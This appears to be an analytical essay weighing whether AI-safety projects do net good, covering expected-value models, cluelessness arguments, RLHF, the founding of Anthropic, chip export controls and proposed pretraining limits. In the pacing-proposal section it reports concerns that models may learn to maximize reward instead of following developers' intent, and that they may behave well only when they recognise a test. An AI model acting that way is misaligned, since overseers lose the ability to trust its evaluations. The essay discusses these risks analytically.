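The change in expected value is the change in each outcome's probability multiplied by that outcome's value, summed over the four outcomes. The changes in probability must sum to zero, so the other three determine the change for Malevolent. DiGiovanni gives a range for everything else.

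| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | whatever makes the total zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The project is meant to make Rogue less likely, but the range includes an increase because the research might speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or draw people away from work that would have reduced the risk more. The range for Other allows for effects on an arms race that ends in a war with new weapons of mass destruction. The values overlap because DiGiovanni doesn't assume that humans would use the universe better than AIs would. Humans might be unusually stubborn about philosophy, or less cooperative. If nobody from Earth spreads into space, alien civilisations might do so instead and use it better or worse than we would.

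He then picks six combinations from these ranges. In the next table, R, B, M and O stand for the four outcomes.

| Row | Change in R, B, M, O (percentage points) | Value of R, B, M, O | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 2.0, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
| 2 | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
| 3 | −0.5, +1, +0.5, −1 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
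| 4 | +0.5, +1, +0.5, −2 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 5 | −0.2, +0.2, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| 6 | −0.2, +0.04, 0, +0.16 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

Rows 1 and 2 differ only in the value of the benevolent future. Write *b* for that value. The change in expected value is then

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × *b*) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = 0.01*b* − 0.0142,

which is positive only if *b* is above 1.42. The threshold is about twice the value of the rogue future, 0.7, because only half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent. Nearly all the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing in these rows. If the whole two points had gone to Benevolent, the project would have broken even at 0.7.

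In row 2, the project's designers misjudge which outcome is better. The project makes an AI takeover less likely, as they intended, but the futures that replace the takeover are worse on average. In DiGiovanni's terms, the project lacks "outcome robustness".

A project can also fail because people misjudge what it changes, which he calls a lack of "implementation robustness". In row 4, work meant to make Rogue less likely makes it more likely. Rogue is worth zero in this row, so the loss comes from displacing a percentage point of Other worth 0.5. In row 6, the project reduces Rogue by as much as in row 5, but most of the probability moves to an Other that is worse than Rogue. With the values in those two rows, the project does good only if at least 37.5 percent of the displaced probability goes to Benevolent.

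DiGiovanni says that he "pulled out of thin air" the exact numbers, and that their arbitrariness is the point. He thinks we have no grounds for narrower ranges, and therefore none for saying whether the project is good. He also warns against averaging the rows. The six results in his table average −0.0016, but without row 2 the average is +0.0005, so its sign depends on which examples he happened to choose.

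The model proves that small changes to plausible-looking inputs can reverse the verdict. It can't show that the ranges are right, and because he chose the rows to illustrate success and failure, they don't indicate how often projects fail. Someone confident that a benevolent human future is worth at least 1.5 and a rogue one no more than 0.7 can accept the model and still approve of the project in rows 1 and 2.

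DiGiovanni also treats the values of the four outcomes as independent, to keep the model simple, and this may make the project look more doubtful than it is. For example, if it is hard for anyone to use the universe well, both the rogue and the benevolent futures will be worth less. We can sometimes compare two outcomes reliably even when we can't put a number on either. Suppose we don't know the value of either future but do know that the benevolent one is worth three times as much as the rogue one. With the probabilities in row 1, and the same values for Malevolent and Other, the project is then worth doing whenever the rogue future is worth more than 0.02.

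The terms in the model cancel only for special combinations of inputs, such as *b* = 1.42, so the model doesn't support counting the side effects as zero.

### From a trillion lives to less than none

DiGiovanni presents his model partly as a reply to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), which argues that the best ways of helping the far future do much more good in expectation than the best ways of helping people now. Its benchmark for helping people now is bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100.

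Their estimate for AI has three inputs. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction or worse, which they consider highly conservative. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen, and that the expected number of future people is 10²⁴. Since $1 billion is ten million lots of $100, the benefit of each $100 is

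10²⁴ × 0.001 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10¹² lives,

or a trillion. With a much smaller future of 10¹⁴ people it is still 100 lives.

An estimate as low as 0.001 lives per $100 requires combining the small future with a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe and assuming that $1 billion would remove only 0.001 percent of that chance. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable. They are less sure of their stronger claim, that no function in any reasonable set gives so low an estimate, and they say it is contentious which numbers are reasonable.

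All three inputs are positive, so even pessimistic values can't make their product negative. But DiGiovanni's range for the effect on Rogue runs from a decrease to an increase. Greaves and MacAskill therefore disagree with him less about the size of the future than about whether a reasonable person could think the spending does net harm.

To include this possibility in the calculation, suppose the $1 billion prevents catastrophe in 1 percent of the futures that would otherwise have one, but causes catastrophe in a small share of the futures that would otherwise be safe. The table gives the share at which the two effects cancel out.

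| Chance of catastrophe without the spending | Share of safe futures spoiled at which the spending does no net good |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 |

The 0.1 percent figure is Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption, and 5 percent was the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that they cite. Christiano put the danger at something like 50 percent if AI is built as fast as possible. Assuming a low danger keeps the estimated benefit small, but it also means that more futures are already safe, so a smaller chance of spoiling them is enough to cancel the benefit. The number of future people doesn't affect whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. If the danger is 0.1 percent and the spending spoils 2 in 100,000 safe futures, each $100 causes an expected loss of about a trillion lives.

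Greaves and MacAskill could reply that their 1 percent is net of any backfiring. They say it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive. If success and failure would be equally large, that is enough for their argument. A 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of failure would leave a fifth of the trillion lives, and even a 50.0001 percent chance of success would leave about two million. To bring the figure below 0.001, the odds have to be almost exactly even, or worse than even. The disagreement is therefore about whether any reasonable person could give such odds.

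Neither side has much evidence on this. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence about the cost-effectiveness of AI-safety work. Their estimate for asteroids has a firmer basis. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Nobody has a comparable count of the AI catastrophes that safety work has prevented or caused.

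Greaves and MacAskill also consider unawareness. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future would probably not have thought of speeding up science, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill respond that one can include a catch-all for possibilities nobody has thought of, and that their figures are reasonable even allowing for unawareness. DiGiovanni disputes this, and the formula can't settle the dispute because the 1 percent already includes that allowance.

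*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people who take a long-term view should not treat existential risk reduction as their only priority. It accepts that doing so would be justified if likely futures fell into two groups by value, so that nearly everything depended on ending up in the extremely good group. But it argues that many interventions can substantially affect the long-term future in other ways, and that ignoring them can lead to harmful decisions. If so, counting only prevented catastrophes leaves out part of a safety project's effect, because the project may also change how good the surviving future is.

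### If the future itself might be bad

Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, examines the case for preventing extinction when we don't know whether the long-term future would be good. He first supposes that we know nothing about it. Every possible utopia then has an equally plausible dystopian counterpart, so by the principle of indifference the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive at the time, but the generations after them would add nothing to its expected value.

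Anyone who sets side effects to zero because their direction is unknown seems to have the same reason to set the value of the distant future to zero, which would remove most of the direct benefit of preventing extinction. Avoiding this requires a reason to expect the future to be good, such as that people generally try to make their lives better. But if such reasons count, reasons to expect side effects to be positive or negative on balance must count too.

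Kruus then supposes that we know a little. He imagines a range of futures, from one where every life is worth living to one where none is, and spreads the probability evenly within the good half and within the bad half. If *N* is the future population and *p* is the probability of the good half, the expected value is roughly *N* × (*p* − ½). He asks how large *p* must be for that value to reach 10¹⁴, the lowest figure that Greaves and MacAskill use.

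| Future population | Probability of a good future needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 50.00000001% |
| 10¹⁸ | 50.01% |
| 10¹⁴ | 100% |
| 30 billion | out of reach |

If the probability of a good outcome is even slightly above 50 percent, a future with 10¹⁸ people would be enormously good in expectation. At 49.99 percent, it would be enormously bad. A larger population increases the size of the expected value but is not evidence about whether the probability is above or below 50 percent.

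Kruus also applies the idea to a published estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion on preventing pandemics. *Axiological Cluelessness* reports that a 50.1 percent chance of a good future would make this spending better value than GiveWell's top charities on most of the estimates. That figure looks wrong, because the text says the spending reduces the risk by 1 percent, but the costs in the columns that allow for cluelessness match a 99 percent reduction. With 1 percent throughout, the lowest cost per year of life saved under complete ignorance is about $3,125 rather than $31.57, compared with $100 for the charities. The required probability of a good future rises from 50.1 to about 81 percent, so the case for preventing pandemics depends much more on optimism about the future than the paper concludes.

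The argument applies less directly to AI. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI takeover might leave a vast population of AIs whose lives could go well or badly. Safety work might then improve a future that will be large in any case, which would be worthwhile even if that future were bad overall. Kruus accepts this, though he suspects that such improvements are harder to achieve than near-term ones. The benefit still depends on safety work making the future better rather than worse.

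### Simulated agents who learn by acting

All of these models treat our ignorance as fixed, but people can also act and learn from the results. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) simulates this process. A forum user published it in July 2026 as an entry in the competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 designed the simulations and wrote the code and the essay. The user chose the line of argument, reproduced the results and endorsed them.

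In the main simulation, an agent can choose one of ten interventions or a safe option worth zero. The computer draws the true value of each intervention from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are harmful. After each choice, the agent gets a noisy reading of how much good the intervention did. Each type of agent has 300 runs of 500 steps.

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
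|---|---|---|
| Precise | Has exact probabilities, and acts when a value drawn from them beats zero | about 661 |
| Free-picking | Has a wide set of probabilities, and picks at random among options that no other option clearly beats | about 670 |
| Defaulting | Has the same wide set, but acts only if even its worst estimate is above zero | 0 |
| Random | Picks interventions at random | near 0 |

An agent that knew the best intervention from the start would average about 770, so the precise and free-picking agents both did well. The defaulting agent never acted in 300 runs, because it needed evidence before it would act and could get evidence only by acting. The free-picking agent began with equally vague beliefs, but its random choices produced evidence. The number of options it couldn't rule out fell from eleven at the start to fewer than two on average by step 100, and to one by the end.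 In a harsher version, where the average intervention was harmful and the readings were noisier, the precise and free-picking agents still did well and the defaulting agent still never acted.

This is a good argument against doing nothing until one is sure, at least where feedback is available. But in the simulation, each reading includes all of an intervention's effects. A funder of AI-safety work can see whether researchers published a result or a legislature passed a law, but may never learn how either affected a race between countries. If every intervention had an unseen side effect 1.5 times as large as its visible effect and in the opposite direction, an agent that immediately found the intervention with the best visible effect would seem to gain 770 but actually lose 385.

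A second simulation removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values, and never learns the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on an arbitrary best guess gained 0.001 on average, the same as flipping a coin and within the margin of error of zero. dan.pandori takes this as a concession to DiGiovanni. However, the average is zero because the design makes both actions equally likely to be the good one, which is simple cluelessness. The simulation doesn't represent complex cluelessness.

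The third model compares two policies over *T* steps. An agent that stays in a familiar area gets 1 per step. An agent that explores enters an unfamiliar area on the first step and learns whether it is favourable or harmful. If it is favourable, the agent stays there and gets 2 per step, including the first. If it is harmful, the agent loses 50 on that step and then returns to the familiar area. Compared with staying, exploring therefore gains *T* if the area is favourable and loses 51 if it is harmful (the 50, plus the 1 the agent would have got by staying). Exploring is better in expectation when the probability of a favourable area is above 51 ÷ (*T* + 51).

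| Number of steps | Probability needed for exploring to be better |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 250 | 17% |
| 500 | 9% |

Suppose an agent can say only that the probability is between 15 and 90 percent. With 500 steps, exploring is better at every point in that range, so even the maximality rule favours it. The same is true for any number of steps *T* above 289. An agent can therefore clearly prefer one policy to another despite being very unsure about the outcome of a single act.

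The result depends on the agent being able to go back after a mistake. If a harmful visit lost 500 instead of 50, the agent would need more than 2,800 steps to justify exploring. If a harmful visit also ended the familiar income for good, exploring would need a probability above 50 percent however many steps there were, because a longer future would raise the loss along with the gain. Some feared harms of AI-safety work, such as starting a race that ends in catastrophe, would be permanent in this way.

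In a comment on the essay, DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default, since he thinks impartial concern doesn't favour it either. He added that discovering *some* new considerations is much easier than discovering all the ones that determine whether an action does good, and in the third model a single visit reveals all of them. He also pointed out that we don't know *T*, and that if it might be short, the harm done while exploring could outweigh the benefit of whatever we learn in time to use.

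The user accepted that DiGiovanni doesn't argue strongly for inaction, and concluded that their main disagreement is empirical. They disagree about how little we know about the long-term effects of our actions and how hard it is to learn more.

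## What AI-safety work has caused so far

The record of AI-safety work so far is partial evidence of how much people can learn about its side effects. Several times, people have acted to make AI safer and something they did not want seems to have followed. People mostly agree about what happened in these cases but disagree about what would have happened without the work, and the size of a side effect is the difference between the two.

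### Training on human feedback

A language model that has only been trained on text continues a passage well but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. One way to fix this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 as safety research, and he later defended the choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

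He did not expect simple versions of RLHF to be enough. People may be unable to judge what a very capable system is doing, and the system may behave well only until it has a chance to misbehave. But he thought researchers could study these failures much better once someone had built the simple version. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need many of the same technical parts.

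RLHF's claimed side effect is that it made chatbots marketable and so sped up the development of dangerous AI. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. In a reply to Christiano's essay on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that ChatGPT had sparked an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

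Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. He and Habryka disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. But Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AI progress three to five times as much as average AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

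Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good sample conversations. He thinks it impressed people mainly because it was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He cites comparisons between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, which showed a real but modest difference. Others in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI might also have trained the two models on different data.

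Habryka's best evidence is Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023. He thought Microsoft had spent months training it with the next best method after RLHF, and he considered the result so bad that it was "economically unviable". If he was right, RLHF made chatbots good enough to sell. However, he was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and a single bad product could have failed for other reasons.

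Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that it matters whether something happens sooner or in a different way, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits. His reply is right, but it weakens his own defence, because if somebody else would soon have caused the side effect, the direct effect is smaller too. For example, if RLHF would have arrived two years later without him, the safety research that depended on it also came only about two years early.

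Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. He argued that many events plausibly affected investment in AI as much as ChatGPT did, and that if each gets credit for a large share, the shares add up to far more than the total. A commenter replied that this is possible if the effects are independent and some are positive and others negative. For example, a hundred such effects of plus or minus $10 billion typically add up to a net change of about $100 billion. As in the earlier random walk, a single side effect can be large without determining the outcome.

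The acceleration may not have been bad. Christiano thinks it may have been good for people to recognize AI's abilities earlier. He also thinks that holding back RLHF would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimated AI for longer and progress jumped when they caught up. He expects that the overhang would have cancelled most of the benefit of the delay.

Wei Dai makes a more general argument, which *Quotes* reproduces. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and officials can see them and are unlikely to release an AI until somebody has solved them. A chatbot that ignores its users' instructions has a very legible problem. Other problems are obscure, and companies may release an AI without solving them. Working on legible problems therefore brings release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones, so Dai thinks this work may do little good or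 even net harm. Christiano had rejected a similar argument because he thought companies without RLHF would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes instead of looking for deeper ones. Microsoft released Sydney despite its obvious problems, which offers some support for Christiano's view.

### Companies founded to make AI safer

Concern about AI risk also helped create some of the companies that now build the most powerful systems. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2021, a group of its employees left to start Anthropic. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they say they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the beginning. They also believed that safety research required working on advanced models, which meant building them.

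The obvious side effect of founding Anthropic was another strong competitor. Some early supporters expected the company to limit this effect by staying slightly behind its rivals. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the funder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public promise. Amodei now writes that the company has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, which implies that it has at times been ahead of its rivals commercially.

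Amodei's main defence is what he calls a "race to the top". He says thousands of candidates have come to Anthropic, many because of some responsible practice, and that he asks those who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, Anthropic has a good side effect that outsiders would hardly notice.

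In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic's example influences its rivals but doubts how much good this does. Job candidates may praise whichever practices they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which could mislead rivals about what attracts people. thezvi also argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, that it could set the same example from second place, and that safety practices at "the top" are still far from adequate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how valuable the good side effect is, and only part of it is about whether the effect exists.

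The most detailed account of what would happen without Anthropic comes from Holden Karnofsky, who works there. He gave it in July 2025 in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks that many AI developers don't believe in the risks, don't want to slow down, and would be delighted if Anthropic left the race, which would also make it easier for them to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly, because the investment and much of the talent would go to others. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but he thinks it would be bad on net if all these people stayed away.

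Karnofsky has a strong interest in this conclusion, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and they have a large financial stake in it. His argument is about leaving in 2025, when several rich companies were already competing, and it applies much less to what would have happened if nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015 or Anthropic in 2021. Without OpenAI there would have been no ChatGPT in 2022, so if ChatGPT set off the race, OpenAI's founding was also a cause.

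It is unclear how far back the influence of AI-safety work goes. A commenter on Christiano's essay noted that ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The commenter added that pre-training such a model on large amounts of text was a natural next step, which an OpenAI researcher took for reasons unrelated to safety. This suggests that somebody would eventually have built these systems without AI-safety work, but it doesn't show how much later, or whether the companies building them would have been more or less careful.

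### Chip export controls

Under President Biden, the United States increasingly restricted exports of advanced chips. A central goal was to slow China's progress on AI, according to Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*. The restrictions were a national-security policy, but some people also support them for AI-safety reasons. Karnofsky, for example, thinks a big lead might make it easier for the United States to negotiate a deal under which nobody races.

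Brookings argues that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with strong models that it said had cost little to train. Chinese engineers had fewer chips than their American rivals, so they had to find ways to use them more efficiently. If the controls caused these discoveries, the discoveries are a second-order effect.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) calls this argument flawed. AI companies everywhere, including American companies with plenty of chips, keep looking for ways to get more from the same computing power, so DeepSeek might have found its methods anyway. RAND also notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips from the American company Nvidia because Chinese chips were too few and too weak. The policy researcher Gregory Allen gave a more specific explanation in testimony to the US House science committee.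 DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading firm, and such firms often run their own data centres and do intense research on making them faster. DeepSeek therefore had expertise in efficient computing that did not come from a shortage of chips.

Another explanation is that the controls were too weak. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failures in how the government applied earlier controls. It also concludes that the controls can still work if officials stop large-scale smuggling and prevent Chinese firms from producing a good alternative. So DeepSeek's success has led some analysts to think the controls did harm by creating a shortage, and others to think the shortage wasn't severe enough. These views imply opposite policies, and the quality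 of DeepSeek's models isn't enough to show which is right.

The controls may also have helped China's own chip industry. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a market research firm's projection that Chinese companies' share of the country's AI chip market will rise to 50 percent in 2026. It also reports that Chinese firms are buying more chips of older types at home, partly to protect themselves against new controls. But it lists other causes, including government pressure and the improving quality of Chinese chips. China's capacity to make older chips grew four times faster than global demand between 2014 and 2025, a period that began long before the Biden rules.

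A rise in Chinese chipmakers' market share can also be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that China makes 100,000 AI chips a year and imports 400,000, so its own chipmakers have 20 percent of the market. If controls cut imports to 100,000, their share rises to 50 percent even if they make no more chips than before. To show that the controls helped them, a study would have to compare the number and quality of their chips with what they would have achieved without the controls.

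According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, limits on selling chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking capacity. Limits on selling the chips themselves have not prevented Chinese developers from building highly competitive models, though these limits may make it harder to offer those models to many users. On this account, the controls have partly achieved their aim, and the evidence that they backfired is weaker than DeepSeek's success suggested.

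Part of China's progress also comes from following American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow it. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and pick up ideas from published research. If these estimates are right, an American company that advances the frontier also helps its Chinese rivals advance, and this applies to Anthropic as much as to companies that care less about safety.

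### A side effect foreseen

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to the power of their models and cross each limit only after reaching some milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) explains that he wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word or piece of a word a probability of a quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and better predictions would lower that figure. Researchers often use a related measure, pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

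No such limit exists yet, but critics have already described how it could go wrong. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan points out that pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers train it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that he warns a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. This could make AI more dangerous, because a model that earns rewards for a badly designed task may learn to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want.

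IT之家 gives the following figures from Kaplan's comparison. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. This is good evidence that developers can get around such a limit through reinforcement learning. The limit would plausibly lead them to do so more than they already do, but that is a prediction about how companies respond to incentives.

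Kaplan also gives figures suggesting that more pretraining may improve safety. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models have tended to score lower for misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 3.19, while Fable 5.2, a large one, scored 2.67. A limit on pretraining could therefore restrict the models that behave best. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, so the larger ones may behave well only when they detect one.

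Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that unused discoveries would pile up. If somebody then stole them, or a company broke the agreement, progress could jump to nearly where it would have been without it. Companies could also cheat. For example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any test containing a Z, however capable it is. A real attempt to cheat would be subtler, and auditors might struggle to recognise it.

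Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. A later jump does net harm only if it outweighs the benefit of the extra time before it, and some limits may last or loosen gradually. They expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and think that a first agreement would make it easier to add limits on other kinds of progress. They describe each side effect and judge how large it might be compared with the benefit, without assuming that the side effects sum to zero. They also suggest changes to reduce each one, such as limiting research on training methods as well. Kaplan likewise proposes combining several measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors working inside the companies.

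Policymakers could foresee much of the side effects of limiting one input because such limits often have similar results. When a rule makes something scarce, people use it more efficiently or turn to substitutes. If the critics of the chip controls are right, Chinese developers did both, with better training methods and domestically made chips. A limit on pretraining would leave reinforcement learning as the substitute. Policymakers can use this pattern to work out where to look for side effects, but not to predict how large they will be.

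Some expected side effects may not occur. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers slow down, China is less likely than many people assume to carry on at the same speed and overtake them, because Chinese developers depend on having American models to follow. If American companies held back each new model for six months, their Chinese rivals would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

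Pachocki's proposal has already had one good effect. To make his case, he published years of OpenAI's internal measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes him acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. Twelve days after the proposal, Kaplan published Anthropic's measurements and said he was responding in kind. The cause is unusually easy to establish here because Kaplan explained why he responded. Pachocki had hoped to encourage openness across the industry, so Kaplan's disclosure was at least partly a direct effect of the proposal.

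### Which cases people remember

A project that prevents an accident leaves nothing to report, while one that goes wrong makes a good story, as does the idea that safety researchers helped to start an arms race. This can badly distort the record. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 projects help, 10 backfire and 50 make no difference. If people write about half of the backfires and a tenth of the successes, they will describe five backfires and four successes. Anyone who knows only those accounts will think backfires are more common, when there are four times as many successes.

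The record of side effects also leaves out those that people foresaw and prevented. If developers heed Kaplan's warning and design a better limit, for example, nobody will observe the harm he predicted. The record will therefore contain mainly side effects that people failed to foresee or chose to accept.

But harm can go unnoticed too. Karnofsky worries that AI could have an accident on the scale of Chernobyl without anyone finding out. Safety work could also contribute to an accident in ways that nobody traces back to it. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that Britain's AI safety institute seems to have had only very limited access when it tested that model before release. The post argues that it would be unsurprising if testers with such access missed dangerous abilities that users later discovered. If a company released a model too early because it had passed a weak test, people would probably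 blame the company or the model long before they blamed the testing programme. Since both successes and failures can stay hidden, we can't simply assume that safety work did better than the stories suggest.

Counting cases also leaves out their size, and one large backfire could outweigh dozens of successes. The available measurements are in weeks of acceleration, billions of dollars or months of lead over China. Someone who counts everyone's welfare equally needs to know how these change the chance of catastrophe and the quality of the future that follows. Christiano and Habryka came close to agreeing on how much ChatGPT increased investment, but that didn't settle whether an extra week would have made the world safer.

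### Karnofsky's odds

In the July 2025 interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Karnofsky whether people could now be reasonably confident that a well-defined AI-safety project would do more good than harm, and whether the odds were about 60 to 40 or closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he had somewhat more clarity than ten years earlier, but not much. For people who want to improve the next several billion years, he thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", though still slightly better than even. He expected them to get closer to even as people learned of more considerations. He was still excited to do the work, and said he had to live with the possibility that his overall impact would be negative.

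His main reason is that efforts to reduce one danger often increase another. He fears that either AIs or the wrong humans will take over the world, and making one less likely can make the other more likely. Most policies either concentrate power over AI or spread it out, so he thinks each has a nearly 50 percent chance of doing harm. Purely technical research has the same problem, because its results influence policymakers. He also doesn't think it's safe just to give a government more options for later, since nobody knows who will be in office when it uses them.

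Karnofsky also describes much more ordinary risks. For example, a researcher who does excellent work may annoy an important person and turn them against the whole subject. He thinks this happens more easily in AI than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, some group is usually working toward the exact opposite of one's goal.

Wiblin's 51-to-49 odds of good over harm apply only if a project matters, and he thought that almost all of this work probably wouldn't. If a project has a 90 percent chance of making no difference and the remaining 10 percent splits 51 to 49, its chance of doing harm is 4.9 percent rather than 49 percent.

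If success would do as much good as failure would do harm, a project with 60 to 40 odds of success is worth a fifth as much as one certain to succeed. At 51 to 49, it is worth only 2 percent as much, so it would need 50 times as much at stake to match the certain project. Karnofsky agrees that not knowing whether the effect is good or bad offsets part of the appeal of working on something so important. He recommends farm animal welfare or global poverty to people who want to be more confident of doing good on a smaller scale. But he thinks the odds are close to 50-50 even for bednets if one counts all future generations.

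Wiblin thought the odds were around 60 to 40 looking only 20 to 50 years ahead, and Karnofsky said he would probably agree that such odds become more reasonable as the scope narrows. Wiblin also suggested that doubling every kind of safety work should have a better result than a single project chosen at random. This may be true, since one project can make up for another's mistakes, but that would not help if all of them contributed to the same race.

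Karnofsky's view carries some weight because he has spent years funding and doing this kind of work, but he reached it by judgement rather than by counting outcomes. It also gives little support for setting the side effects to zero, because his odds are for a project's whole impact, including its direct effect. If those odds are close to even for a project that aims to do good, he must think its side effects could be comparable in size to the intended benefit.

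### Have discoveries reversed people's verdicts?

DiGiovanni argues that we should expect more surprises because earlier discoveries have often overturned altruists' views. In the question session of July 2026, West asked him for the clearest example of a discovery that moved someone's estimates from a narrow range on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other. DiGiovanni suggested the campaign against beef. He guessed that many people who cared about animals had thought it clearly good, and then clearly bad once they knew about the extra chickens.

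DiGiovanni had also listed early efforts to raise awareness of AI risk, which he thought must have seemed robustly good at the time. West doubted this. He guessed that most people involved had thought harm quite possible from the start, so their estimates already ranged from negative to positive. DiGiovanni replied that clear reversals are harder to find in work on the long-term future because people who do that work mostly accept that they should be very uncertain. This explanation is fair, but it means that few of the reversals his argument needs can come from AI safety. Another participant added that historical examples of distant harm may be less persuasive than they look, since research on the persistence of past events' effects generally finds them weaker than one might imagine, but accepted that a lack of past reversals doesn't rule out future ones.

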